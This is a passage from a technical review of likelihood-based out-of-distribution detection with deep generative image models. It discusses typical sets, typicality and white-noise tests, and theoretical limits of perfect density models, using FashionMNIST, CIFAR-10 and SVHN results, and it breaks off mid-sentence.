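For discrete images, a sum replaces the integral. Nalisnick and colleagues use the standard definition of a typical set, which concerns sequences of $N$ independent draws $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ from the same distribution. For a small positive number $\epsilon$, the set contains every sequence that satisfies

$$\mathbb{H}[p]-\epsilon \;\le\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) \;\le\; \mathbb{H}[p]+\epsilon.$$

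The middle quantity is the average negative log-probability of the draws in the sequence. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the entropy as $N$ grows. For any $\epsilon$, a long enough sequence therefore belongs to the typical set with probability greater than $1-\epsilon$. The logarithm of the set's size is at most $N(\mathbb{H}[p]+\epsilon)$.

In the black-and-white model, one can treat the 784 pixels as the draws, so that each image is a sequence. The entropy is

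$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.971$$

bits per pixel. The all-black image averages 0.737 bits per pixel, which differs from the entropy by 0.234. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the typical set consists of the images with between 404 and 537 black pixels. It contains more than 99.99% of the probability and leaves out the most probable image.

For the Gaussian, Nalisnick and colleagues apply the definition to a single image, with $N = 1$. Substituting the Gaussian's density and entropy, and using natural logarithms, reduces the condition to

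$$\frac{1}{2}\left|d-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right| \le \epsilon.$$

Any point at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the mean satisfies this for every $\epsilon$. A larger $\epsilon$ widens the set into a shell around that distance. For a 784-pixel image, the left-hand side is $d/2 = 392$ at the mean. Its standard deviation across samples, before taking the absolute value, is about 20. Setting $\epsilon = 60$ gives a shell from about $25.8\sigma$ to $30.1\sigma$, which contains more than 99% of samples but not the mean.

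The typical set describes where samples fall, but leaving an image out of it does not make that image any rarer. In the first example, the all-black image would have probability $2^{-578}$ whether or not the set included it. The smallest set containing 95% of the probability would include the all-black image, because building such a set means taking the most probable images first. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the typical set is not the smallest high-probability set, although its size is of the same order. They base a detector on it that can reject images for having an unusually high likelihood as well as an unusually low one.

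### Converting the measured score into a probability

The figures below are arithmetic based on the BPD values that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for their FashionMNIST model, not results that they reported. The all-black image scored 0.339 BPD, and

$$0.339 \times 784 \approx 266 \text{ bits}, \qquad 2^{-266} \approx 10^{-80}.$$

An average clothing image from the test set needs 2,319 bits, which means a probability of about $10^{-698}$. The all-black image, at $10^{-80}$, is therefore vastly more probable. But if this were its exact probability, the chance of finding it even once among a billion samples would still be only about $10^{-71}$.

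An image would need a much lower BPD to appear regularly. A probability of one in a hundred corresponds to about 0.0085 BPD, and one in a million to about 0.025. A score of 0.339 is far below the clothing average of 2.958, but over 784 pixels it still corresponds to a tiny probability.

However, $10^{-80}$ is only an estimated lower bound on the probability of generating the stored all-black image. By Jensen's inequality, a score computed with pixel noise gives a lower bound on the probability of the stored image. Nalisnick and colleagues define their log-likelihood using a single random draw of noise, so 0.339 is an estimate of that bound. If the estimate is accurate, the model generates the all-black image with probability at least about $10^{-80}$. The true probability could be higher, and proving that the image is rare would require an upper bound.

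For the image to appear once in a million samples, the true probability would have to exceed the bound by about 246 bits, or 0.314 BPD. In the *Flow++* comparison, uniform noise added 0.127 BPD, which gives some idea of the likely error. An error of that size here would be about 100 bits and would put the true probability around $10^{-50}$, still far too low to observe. But the 0.127 figure is an average over photographs under a different model, and the error could be larger where the density changes sharply within a unit cube. Averaging the density itself, rather than its logarithm, over many draws of noise would estimate the probability directly.

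A good average likelihood on clothing cannot rule out frequent black samples either. Theis and colleagues present an argument by van den Oord and Dambre about a mixture that draws 1% of its samples from a good model $p$ and 99% from a bad one $q$, such as pure noise:

$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\right] \;\ge\; \log p(x)-\log 100.$$

Almost all of the samples are noise, but the log-likelihood of any image falls by at most $\log 100$, or about 6.6 bits. The log-likelihoods of different CIFAR-10 models can differ by thousands of bits.

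A similar calculation applies to black images. Suppose someone alters a clothing model so that it outputs a black image once in every hundred samples and is otherwise unchanged. The probability of each clothing image falls by 1%, which adds about 0.0145 bits per image, or less than 0.00002 BPD. The published averages for clothing would look the same to three decimal places. Black images would appear regularly, and their BPD would be even lower than the one measured for Glow. An image can therefore have a high density whether the model produces it often or never, so the evidence that Glow does not generate black images has to come from its samples.

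### How narrow the peak must be

Most viewers could not tell a completely black image from one whose pixel values are all 0, 1 or 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. There are $3^{784}$, or about $2^{1243}$, images of this kind, including the all-black one. If each had a probability of $2^{-266}$, their total probability would be

$$3^{784} \times 2^{-266} \approx 2^{977},$$

when it cannot exceed 1. Almost all of these images must therefore have a far lower probability than the all-black one. Here it does no harm that 0.339 BPD gives only a lower bound on the probability, because a higher value would make the total larger still.

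The same limit applies to their average score. If $n$ images have a total probability of at most 1, their negative base-2 log-probabilities must average at least $\log_2 n$. For the nearly black images, this is about 1,243 bits, or 1.585 BPD. Adding a practically invisible random variation of one or two grey levels to the all-black image must therefore raise its BPD from 0.339 to an average of at least 1.585, more than four times as high.

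Suppose every image made by raising some of the black image's pixels to 1 or 2 also had a probability of $2^{-266}$. The images with up to 40 altered pixels would have a combined probability of about one quarter, which is possible, but including those with 41 would bring the total above 1. Some images that differ from black by one or two grey levels in just over 5% of their pixels must therefore have a lower probability.

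The change-of-variables formula shows how steep the peak is in Glow. The noise has a standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, and its base-2 log-density is never higher than

$$-392\log_2(2\pi) \approx -1{,}039.$$

The all-black image has a log-density of about −266, so the volume term must contribute at least 774 bits. With distances measured in grey levels, this means the network stretches the space around the image by a factor of almost 2 per dimension, on average. Moving one grey level away from black therefore changes the corresponding noise by about two standard deviations. By contrast, if the noise for the average clothing image lies at the usual distance of 28 from zero, the network shrinks the space around that image to about half its size per dimension.

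None of these limits determines the total probability of images that look black. A narrow peak can be surrounded by a broad region of lower density, which could contain a substantial share of the probability even if no image in it came close to the maximum density. Measuring how much probability surrounds an image requires other methods, such as estimating the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the distribution extends around that image.

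### Limits of the calculation

The results for independent pixels and for the Gaussian rely on adding up many independent contributions, whose random variations largely cancel out. Pixels in photographs depend strongly on one another, and a dataset may contain several different kinds of image, so high dimension alone does not guarantee that all samples have similar log-probabilities.

*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) includes a histogram of the log-probabilities of 50,000 ImageNet test images at 64 × 64 pixels, calculated with an energy model, a network that learns log-probabilities directly. Most of the values follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell shape with a longer tail on one side. A second, smaller peak comes from greyscale photographs, to which the model assigns much higher probabilities than to colour ones.

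The greyscale photographs are in the dataset, so draws from it do include images with unusually high probability. If greyscale images made up 1% of a distribution, they would make up 1% of its samples, even if they fell outside a narrow band around the overall entropy. An unusually high score is therefore not enough to show that an image will be missing from the samples. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that, for Glow, the likelihoods of generated images vary more widely than those of the training images.

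The Gaussian calculation applies exactly to the noise from which a flow generates images. Nearly every image from the FashionMNIST Glow model starts from noise at a distance of about 28 from zero, but this does not determine where the noise for the all-black image lies. Because the volume term also affects density, the image with the highest density need not be the one generated from zero noise. An image's density, and therefore a continuous model's typical set, also depends on the coordinates used to describe the image.

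The calculation does not explain why a model trained on clothing has its highest density at the all-black image. A Gaussian's density is highest at its mean, but the all-black image is not the mean of FashionMNIST. Pixel values cannot be negative, so the average image could be completely black only if every training image were. In the example with independent pixels, the all-black image is the most probable because the example makes each pixel more likely to be black than white. If the two probabilities were swapped, the all-white image would be the most probable and just as rare among the samples. The same calculation would work for a peak at medium grey or at one particular picture of a shirt.

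## Statistical tests: does the typical set explain the failure?

A high-dimensional Gaussian gives its highest density to an image that never appears among its samples. In their paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that trained image models behave similarly, and that unfamiliar images score highly because they lie in high-density regions outside the model's typical set. Ordinary images should fall inside that set.

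### The typicality test

The test checks whether a batch of $M$ images could all have come from the model. No formula gives the entropy of a large neural network model, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimate it with the average negative log-likelihood of the $N$ training images, $\hat{\mathbb{H}}$. They then measure how far the average for the new batch $\tilde{x}_1, \ldots, \tilde{x}_M$ lies from this estimate, in either direction:

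$$\hat\epsilon = |A - \hat{\mathbb{H}}|, \qquad A = -\frac{\log p(\tilde{x}_1) + \cdots + \log p(\tilde{x}_M)}{M}.$$

In the original measurements, the FashionMNIST Glow averaged 2.902 BPD on its training images and 1.833 on digits. A batch of digits with that average would have a distance of 1.069 BPD from the training average, or about 838 bits per image.

Even a batch of clothing images will differ a little from the estimate by chance, so the threshold must allow for some difference. Nalisnick and colleagues set aside 5,000 images of the same kind as the training data and bootstrapped 50 batches of size $M$ from them, sampling with replacement. They calculated $\hat\epsilon$ for each batch and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these values. The test rejects any new batch whose $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds the threshold.

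The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test rejected. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces, in the same format as MNIST.

| Model and training data | Images tested | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
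| | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

For these five models, the test wrongly rejected at most 5% of the batches that matched the training data. It also detected batches with unusually low likelihoods. With Glow trained on SVHN, it rejected 98% of two-image CIFAR-10 batches.

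The improvement with batch size is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The average likelihood of a large batch is close to its expected value even if individual images have very different likelihoods, so the test can succeed without the geometry that makes a Gaussian's samples avoid its peak. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a standard t-test, which checks whether two groups differ in average likelihood. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST and batches of 10 images, the t-test rejected 100% of MNIST batches and 67% of NotMNIST batches, almost the same as the typicality test.

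Larger batches cannot help if the two datasets have the same average likelihood. Under a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihoods of NotMNIST letters and FashionMNIST clothing overlapped almost perfectly. A different test, comparing the gradients of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels, rejected every batch of 10 NotMNIST images. The PixelCNN therefore contained information that separates letters from clothing, but that information was not in the likelihood value alone.

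Glow trained on CelebA had the same problem with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The likelihoods of all three datasets peaked at nearly the same value, and the average for the CIFAR images was closer to the entropy estimate than the average for held-out faces. No threshold could have rejected the CIFAR images as a group while accepting the faces. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch.

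The test's results also depend on how the entropy is estimated. The hypothesis concerns the model's own typical set, so the natural estimate would use images generated by the model. When Nalisnick and colleagues tried this with the FashionMNIST Glow, the test rejected no NotMNIST batches of 10 or 25 images. With the ImageNet Glow, the rejection rate for SVHN batches of two fell from 78% to 29%. They attribute the poorer results mostly to the wider spread of likelihoods among generated images. The test works best when it compares new images with the training images, but this checks less directly whether the new images belong to the model's typical set.

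### One black image and one digit

Judging by the original scores, the all-black image should be easier to detect than a single digit, though the batch results do not include it. The all-black image's BPD is 2.619 below the clothing average, while the average digit's is 1.125 below. BPD varies enough among clothing images that many digits fall within their range.

Averaging narrows that range. If the scores of single clothing images have standard deviation $s$, the average of $M$ independent images has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{M}$. Measured against this spread, one black image lies $2.619/s$ from the clothing average, and a typical batch of $M$ digits lies $1.125\sqrt{M}/s$ from it. The two are equal when

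$$M = \left(\frac{2.619}{1.125}\right)^2 \approx 5.4.$$

One black image is therefore about as unusual as a batch of five or six digits, which falls between the batches of two that the test usually accepted and the batches of ten that it always rejected. The comparison is rough, because clothing scores may not follow a bell curve and the batch experiments used newly trained models. A digit detector also has to handle many different images, some of which score much like clothing, while the all-black image never varies.

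### Distance from the Gaussian shell

Another test for typicality uses a flow to check whether the noise for an image lies at the usual distance from zero. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, tried this on single images with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. For 3,072 pixel values, the usual distance is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4, and the more an image's distance differed from this, the more likely they considered it to be OOD.

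Compared with rejecting low likelihoods, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.075 to 0.744. But it lowered the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.229 on CelebA, and from 0.938 to 0.123 on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. CelebA faces lay farther from the shell than CIFAR-10 test images in only 23% of pairs.

One reason is that Glow did not place CIFAR-10 images on the shell either. Choi and colleagues found that the average distances from zero for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54. For true Gaussian noise of this dimension, the distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so even 54 is noticeably too small. They suggest that maximum-likelihood training pulls the training images towards zero, where the noise density is highest. The model then generates images from noise that differs from the noise it assigns to real images.

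Nalisnick and colleagues applied a version of the shell test to batches, again using the bootstrap to set the threshold. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test rejected 96% of NotMNIST batches at size 2, but no MNIST batches at size 2, 10 or 25. Their likelihood test rejected every MNIST batch at size 10.

The two tests can disagree because the shell test ignores the volume term. Write $z = f(x)$ for the noise and $V(x)$ for the volume term, and let $\bar{V}$ be the average volume term over the model's samples. With natural logarithms, the flow's density formula gives

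$$-\log p(x) - \mathbb{H}[p] = \frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert z\rVert^2-d\right) - \left(V(x)-\bar{V}\right).$$

The shell test uses only the first bracket. As Laine and Tomlin (2020) also point out in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, distance from the shell measures typicality only if the flow preserves volume.

The volume term must account for much of the digits' higher score. In the original measurements, digits scored 882 bits higher than clothing on average. Moving 784-dimensional noise from a distance of 28 from the origin to zero raises its log-density by 392 nats, or about 566 bits. So if the noise for clothing lies on or inside the shell, the volume term must supply at least 316 of the 882 bits, even if the noise for every digit is exactly zero.

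Choi and colleagues consider it "premature" to treat the difference between density and probability mass as the sole reason for the failure on SVHN. Their main evidence is that WAIC, a score that combines the likelihoods of several models and penalizes disagreement between them, separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 perfectly without measuring typicality. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce that result. The distances from the shell are a better reason to doubt this explanation is complete, because they show that an argument about ideal Gaussian noise does not describe where a trained Glow places real images.

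### Whether image log-probabilities concentrate

A typicality test for single images works best if nearly all ordinary images have similar log-probabilities. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, question whether photographs meet this condition. They knew of proofs only for log-concave distributions, which are single-peaked and include the Gaussian, and for stationary ergodic processes, which are long sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout. Collections of photographs fit neither description in general.

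In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to calculate the log-probability of a 64 × 64 greyscale ImageNet image directly, then scored 50,000 test images. The log-densities spanned 34.4 decibels per pixel, where 10 decibels means a tenfold difference in density for each pixel. Over 4,096 pixels, the highest density was therefore about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the lowest. A set of 50,000 samples from any Gaussian of the same dimension would span only about 0.4 decibels per pixel.

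Images at both ends of this range appear in the same dataset, so differences in volume must almost cancel the differences in density. Photographs therefore show the trade-off between density and volume behind the typical-set argument, but their likelihoods do not fall in a narrow band. Guth and colleagues found a similarly skewed distribution for CelebA and CIFAR-10.

The exact range is uncertain. It corresponds to about 11.4 bits per pixel, more than the 8 bits in a stored pixel, so some of it probably reflects variations in density within a single grey level. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly the same values, but both could share an error. Still, the range is so much wider than a Gaussian's that correcting a modest error would not reduce it to a narrow band.

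The wide range of densities among real photographs weakens a two-sided test on single images. If the test has to accept almost all real photographs, from sparse pictures on blank backgrounds to dense textures, it will also accept many unfamiliar images. It might still reject a uniform image, since the network gave a plain grey one a higher density than any of the example photographs that Guth and colleagues display. The network gave uniform noise a lower density than any of those photographs.

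### Typical sets of an imperfect model

The model's typical set may also differ from that of the data. Laine and Tomlin studied this using data with a known density. They sampled points in 100 dimensions from a mixture of 20 widely separated Gaussians, then trained five models, also mixtures of 20 Gaussians, from different random starting points. Each model could have represented the data perfectly, but used only about 12 of its Gaussians, so it had to place some probability in the empty regions between the true clusters.

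Laine and Tomlin made each typical set wide enough to contain about 95% of its own distribution's samples. Each learned typical set also contained between 93% and 96% of the true samples, but the true typical set contained only 34% to 43% of the points that the models generated. A test based on one of these models would correctly accept real data, but would also accept many points that the true distribution almost never produces.

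Requiring a point to be typical under all five models largely solved the problem in this experiment. Of the generated points that passed, 94.8% were also in the true typical set. The models made different mistakes, so a point that one model put in the wrong place was often atypical under another.

These percentages may not apply to image models, because the clusters in the experiment were far apart and training had settled on poor solutions. But the experiment identifies an error that a typicality test cannot detect using one model alone. If a trained model assigns substantial probability to the wrong region, and ordinary likelihoods to the images in it, those images will count as typical under that model.

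### Testing residuals for white noise

Wang and colleagues proposed a test that does not rely on likelihoods. They treat an image as a sequence of pixel values, predict each value from the earlier ones, and subtract the prediction to get a residual. If the predictions are right for the training distribution, the residuals of images from that distribution form white noise, with no correlation between positions. An unfamiliar image may contain structure that the model predicts badly, which leaves correlations in its residuals. When they applied a model trained on CIFAR-10 to photographs of faces, facial outlines remained visible in the residuals.

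To measure these correlations, they scale the residuals $T_1, \ldots, T_d$ to have an average of zero and a variance of one across the training distribution. They then compare values that lie $l$ positions apart:

$$r_l = \frac{T_1T_{1+l} + T_2T_{2+l} + \cdots + T_{d-l}T_d}{d-l}, \qquad Q = d\sum_l r_l^2.$$

An image with a larger $Q$ is more likely to be OOD. For 32 × 32 colour images, the test uses only separations that are multiples of 96, which compare each value with those directly above or below it. Correlations at other separations mostly added noise.

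This test can detect patterns that a shell test misses. Suppose the squares of the first two residuals add up to 2, and the sequence repeats those two values to the end. The sum of all the squares is exactly $d$, so the sequence lies on the shell, but comparing values two positions apart reveals the repetition.

Wang and colleagues compared their white-noise test with one-sided and two-sided likelihood tests on single images. The two-sided test measured how far an image's log-likelihood was from the median for ordinary images. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The two VAEs had 64 and 512 latent variables. For the VAEs, the white-noise test used a linear model of each VAE's own residuals.

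| Model | Images tested | Low likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| VAE, 64 variables | SVHN | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| | CelebA | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| VAE, 512 variables | SVHN | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| | CelebA | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Single Gaussian | SVHN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

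Checking for both high and low likelihoods greatly improved detection of SVHN but worsened detection of CelebA for every model. CelebA's faces tended to have low likelihoods, and a two-sided test is less sensitive to these because it also checks for high ones.

The last model in the table is a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. It ranked house numbers above CIFAR-10 images even more consistently than PixelCNN++ did, so the reversed ranking can occur without a neural network. A Gaussian gives higher density to images closer to its mean, with distance adjusted for the variances and correlations of the pixels. By this measure, house numbers were closer to the mean than most CIFAR-10 images.

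Wang and colleagues argue that the success of their test shows a model can rank images poorly by likelihood without being badly calibrated. The Gaussian result also limits that argument, because a single Gaussian is a very crude model of photographs, yet its residuals separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.95. A successful white-noise test is therefore not good evidence that the model's densities are accurate.

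The white-noise test may also depend on simple differences in texture. Wang and colleagues tested models trained on CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 categories that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10. The white-noise AUROC was only 0.58 for the autoregressive model and 0.60 for the Gaussian, but 0.84 and 0.80 for the VAEs. In another experiment, with artificially generated images, the white-noise test no longer consistently outperformed the likelihood tests.

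### What an unusual likelihood says about its cause

An accurate model can give unusual images high densities. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source of images, so they could estimate the true densities. They trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy model on 80,000 of its samples. To create outliers, they set half of the VAE's latent variables to zero, the centre of their distribution. Like the centre of a Gaussian, these images should have higher densities than ordinary samples, and both trained models correctly scored them higher.

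Nobody knows the true density of images of house numbers, or of an all-black image, under the distribution that produced the training data. The model might give them a high density because the true distribution does, or because training did not fit that region accurately. A two-sided test would reject the image in either case, since it uses only how far the image's likelihood is from the usual value.

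Rejection also doesn't show that the model never generates the image. The altered clothing model described earlier produces the all-black image once in every hundred samples, but the test would still reject it. The test accepted letters under the PixelCNN because their likelihoods were ordinary, whether or not that model could generate them.

To find the cause of a high score, researchers therefore have to compare models or training data that differ in a known way, or examine how the model calculates the score.

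## Proofs: what a perfect density model could and could not detect

Several papers set training errors aside. They assume a perfect model, whose density equals that of the distribution the training data came from, and work out what its scores could detect.

### An accurate model that ranks inputs the wrong way round

Zhang and Wischik show with two Gaussians that the failure can survive a perfect fit. Familiar numbers come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unfamiliar numbers come from a Gaussian with the same mean and a much smaller standard deviation, $\varepsilon$. If $p$ is the exact density of the familiar numbers, the average log-density is

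$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \begin{cases} 1/2 & \text{for familiar numbers,} \\ \varepsilon^2/2 & \text{for unfamiliar numbers.} \end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the averages are −1.42 and −0.92, so the unfamiliar numbers score higher. In a random pair, the familiar number has the higher density only when it is closer to zero, which has probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\varepsilon$. The AUROC is therefore about 0.06 even though this model has no error, close to the 0.083 that Serrà and colleagues measured on house numbers.

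Zhang and Wischik conclude that the original result was never a paradox. They distinguish outlier detection, which tests whether an input is extreme for the training distribution, from deciding which of two distributions an input came from. A value near zero is not an outlier for the wider Gaussian, so a low-density test correctly accepts it. But an experiment with CIFAR-10 and SVHN requires deciding between two distributions, which is impossible using the density of only one.

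The Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that, among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, a test on the ratio of the two densities catches the most unfamiliar inputs. For the two Gaussians, the ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} = \varepsilon\exp\left[\frac{x^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}-1\right)\right].$$

The ratio is lowest at zero, so the ratio test rejects numbers near zero and accepts the rest. Its AUROC is about 0.94, and no other test can have a higher one. If half of all inputs come from each Gaussian, an input of exactly zero has a 10 in 11 chance of being unfamiliar.

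The example proves that a perfect model can fail, but photographs of house numbers may not relate to CIFAR-10 the way the narrow Gaussian relates to the wide one. The example also assumes that the second distribution is known, but someone protecting a classifier from strange inputs usually does not know what those inputs will be.

### Testing one image against every alternative

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no test using a score calculated from a single image works against every alternative, even with exact knowledge of the training distribution.

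The black-and-white model with independent pixels shows why likelihood has this limitation. An image's probability in that model depends only on how many of its 784 pixels are black. Suppose we rearrange each sample's pixels so that all the black ones come first. Each image becomes a black block above a white block, which looks nothing like random speckle, but its probability is unchanged. The rearranged images therefore have the same distribution of likelihoods as ordinary samples, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A typicality test cannot separate them either, because it uses only the likelihood.

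A test that used the arrangement of the pixels would detect these images, but the same construction would produce a different alternative distribution that the test could not distinguish from the training distribution $P$. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the test's score for image $x$. To sample from the alternative, one draws a score from its distribution under $P$, then chooses among the images with that score using different odds from those of $P$. The alternative differs from $P$, but its scores have the same distribution, so any threshold rejects the same share of images from each. The proof requires only that, with positive probability, the score does not determine the image.

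Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points from a two-dimensional Gaussian whose density depends only on distance from the centre. In one alternative, they flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, which moves all the points into two of the four quadrants. In another, they move every point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. Both alternatives look different from the original cloud, but their log-densities under the original Gaussian have exactly the same distribution as those of the original points.

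The same freedom affects the choice of which inputs to reject. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution. With a standard Gaussian, one could reject the 5% of probability in the tails or 5% in a band around the mean. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to the typical set. Replacing one typical image with the most probable image gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability.

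These arguments rule out a universal detector, but they do not explain the measurements on SVHN. The alternatives in the proof give an AUROC of 0.5, whereas SVHN gave values far below that. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank the two datasets backwards, so it does carry information about how they differ.

### What overlap implies

Zhang and colleagues next consider distributions whose supports overlap, which means that the alternative sometimes produces inputs that the training distribution could also produce. They prove that no test can then separate the two perfectly. For integer images, the reason is simple. If both distributions can produce the same image, a test that accepts it will sometimes accept an unfamiliar input, and a test that rejects it will sometimes reject a familiar one. The sum of the two error rates cannot fall below

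$$\sum_x \min\{P(x),Q(x)\},$$

where $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ is the alternative.

For continuous data, the theorem requires the two distributions to have densities in the same region, a condition its statement omits. Without this condition, the diagonal line is a counterexample. Every point on the line lies within the support of the two-dimensional Gaussian, but a test for equal coordinates would catch every point from the line, with zero probability of wrongly rejecting a point from the Gaussian.

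Even where the theorem applies, the unavoidable error may be too small to matter. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, all drawn independently from the same one of the two Gaussians in the earlier example. The sum of the squared pixel values averages 784 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of about 40, and about 8 for unfamiliar images, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The supports overlap completely, yet classifying images by whether this sum exceeds 100 would almost never give a wrong answer. A low-density test would still rank nearly every pair of familiar and unfamiliar images the wrong way round.

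Overlap has another consequence: a wrong model can detect unfamiliar inputs better than the true one. Zhang and colleagues construct such a model by making its density proportional to the ratio of the two true densities,

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{C}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

provided that the total $C$ is finite. Ranking inputs by this model's density is the same as ranking them by the optimal ratio. The table shows a small example with only three possible images.

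| Image | Training distribution | Alternative | Ratio | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 11% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3 | 53% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 2 | 36% |

The true probabilities rank A highest, although the alternative distribution produces A even more often than the training distribution does. Scoring by the true probabilities gives an AUROC of 0.355. The wrong model ranks A lowest and reaches 0.655, the best possible for this pair of distributions, although it would generate the training images poorly.

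To find an example with neural networks, Zhang and colleagues needed a training distribution with a known density, so they treated samples from a published Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the real data. They then trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of these samples for only 50 epochs. On new samples, the second model averaged 3.67 BPD, compared with 3.45 for the true density, a difference of about 676 bits per image. But it was better at distinguishing the samples from photographs of celebrities' faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the true density. Its training errors had worsened the scores of the faces more than those of the samples. The gain was small and involved only one set of unfamiliar images, but it shows that the effect can occur in a neural network.

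Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, found a larger difference in a Glow model trained on real CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC for detecting traffic signs from low likelihood was 0.631 after 50 epochs and 0.550 after full training. They explain this with the overlap argument. Nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10, so their result cannot show that a wrong model beat the true one, but it does show that further training can make detection worse. Stopping early did not, however, help Nalisnick and colleagues detect house numbers.

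Zhang and colleagues regard these consequences as reasons to doubt that CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap. That inference is weak, because the consequences are ordinary features of overlapping distributions, though they may be surprising for image datasets. The two Gaussians overlap, so no model can separate them perfectly, and a wrong model could outperform the true density.

### Whether CIFAR-10 could contain a house number

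If the supports of the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap, the true density of the familiar distribution is a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1, because it is positive for every familiar image and zero for every unfamiliar one. Any trained model that ranks the unfamiliar images higher must overestimate their density.

Zhang and colleagues believe that the standard pairs of datasets have separate supports. They would not expect the CIFAR-10 distribution to produce a house number, or the FashionMNIST distribution to produce a handwritten digit, even in an infinite number of samples. They therefore consider estimation error, the difference between the trained model's distribution and the true one, a more plausible cause of the model's high density on these images than a high true density. They acknowledge that nobody can test whether the supports are separate.

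Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, take a position between the two sides. They write the average log-likelihood of images from another distribution $Q$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(Y)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-\mathbb{H}[Q].$$

The first term measures how poorly the model fits $Q$, and the second is the entropy of $Q$. If $Q$ has the same support as the training distribution but much lower entropy, its images can have higher likelihoods even under a perfect model. If the supports are separate, the first term would be infinite under a perfect model, so the average log-likelihood would be minus infinity. Trained models give finite averages, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit "may indeed be part of the issue".

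But a finite average is weak evidence of a serious error. A flow built on Gaussian noise gives every image a positive density, so it can never match a distribution with gaps. It is harder to tell whether the flow's density in a gap is much too high.

The FashionMNIST measurements show how hard this is. An average of 1.833 BPD for MNIST digits corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-433}$ per image, if the score equals the log-probability. The model overestimates the probability of a particular digit image if the true value is zero, but underestimates it if the true value is $10^{-400}$. No one could tell these cases apart from any collection of clothing photographs, and both are consistent with the intuition that digits would never appear.

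The case for estimation error is even weaker for the all-black image, whose score corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-80}$. If the process behind FashionMNIST, including photography and image processing, accidentally produced a blank picture once in a trillion attempts, the true probability would be $10^{-12}$, far above the model's figure. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model overestimates or underestimates the image's true probability.

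Trained flows also show that an image can be absent from a distribution's samples without having a low density. Kamkari and colleagues report that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gives its own samples noticeably lower likelihoods than it gives unfamiliar images. If we treated this flow's samples as the real data, as Zhang and colleagues did with Glow, a perfect model of that data would also rank the unfamiliar images above the samples. The absence of house numbers from samples is therefore not enough to show that their true density is zero, and that claim has to rest on what CIFAR-10 is meant to contain.

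Le Lan and Dinh question the assumption of separate supports on different grounds. Adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to a distribution makes its density positive everywhere, so any two noisy image distributions overlap. This is correct, but the amount of overlap can be tiny. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and that an unfamiliar colour image of 3,072 values differs from every training image by at least ten grey levels per value. Its density is at most

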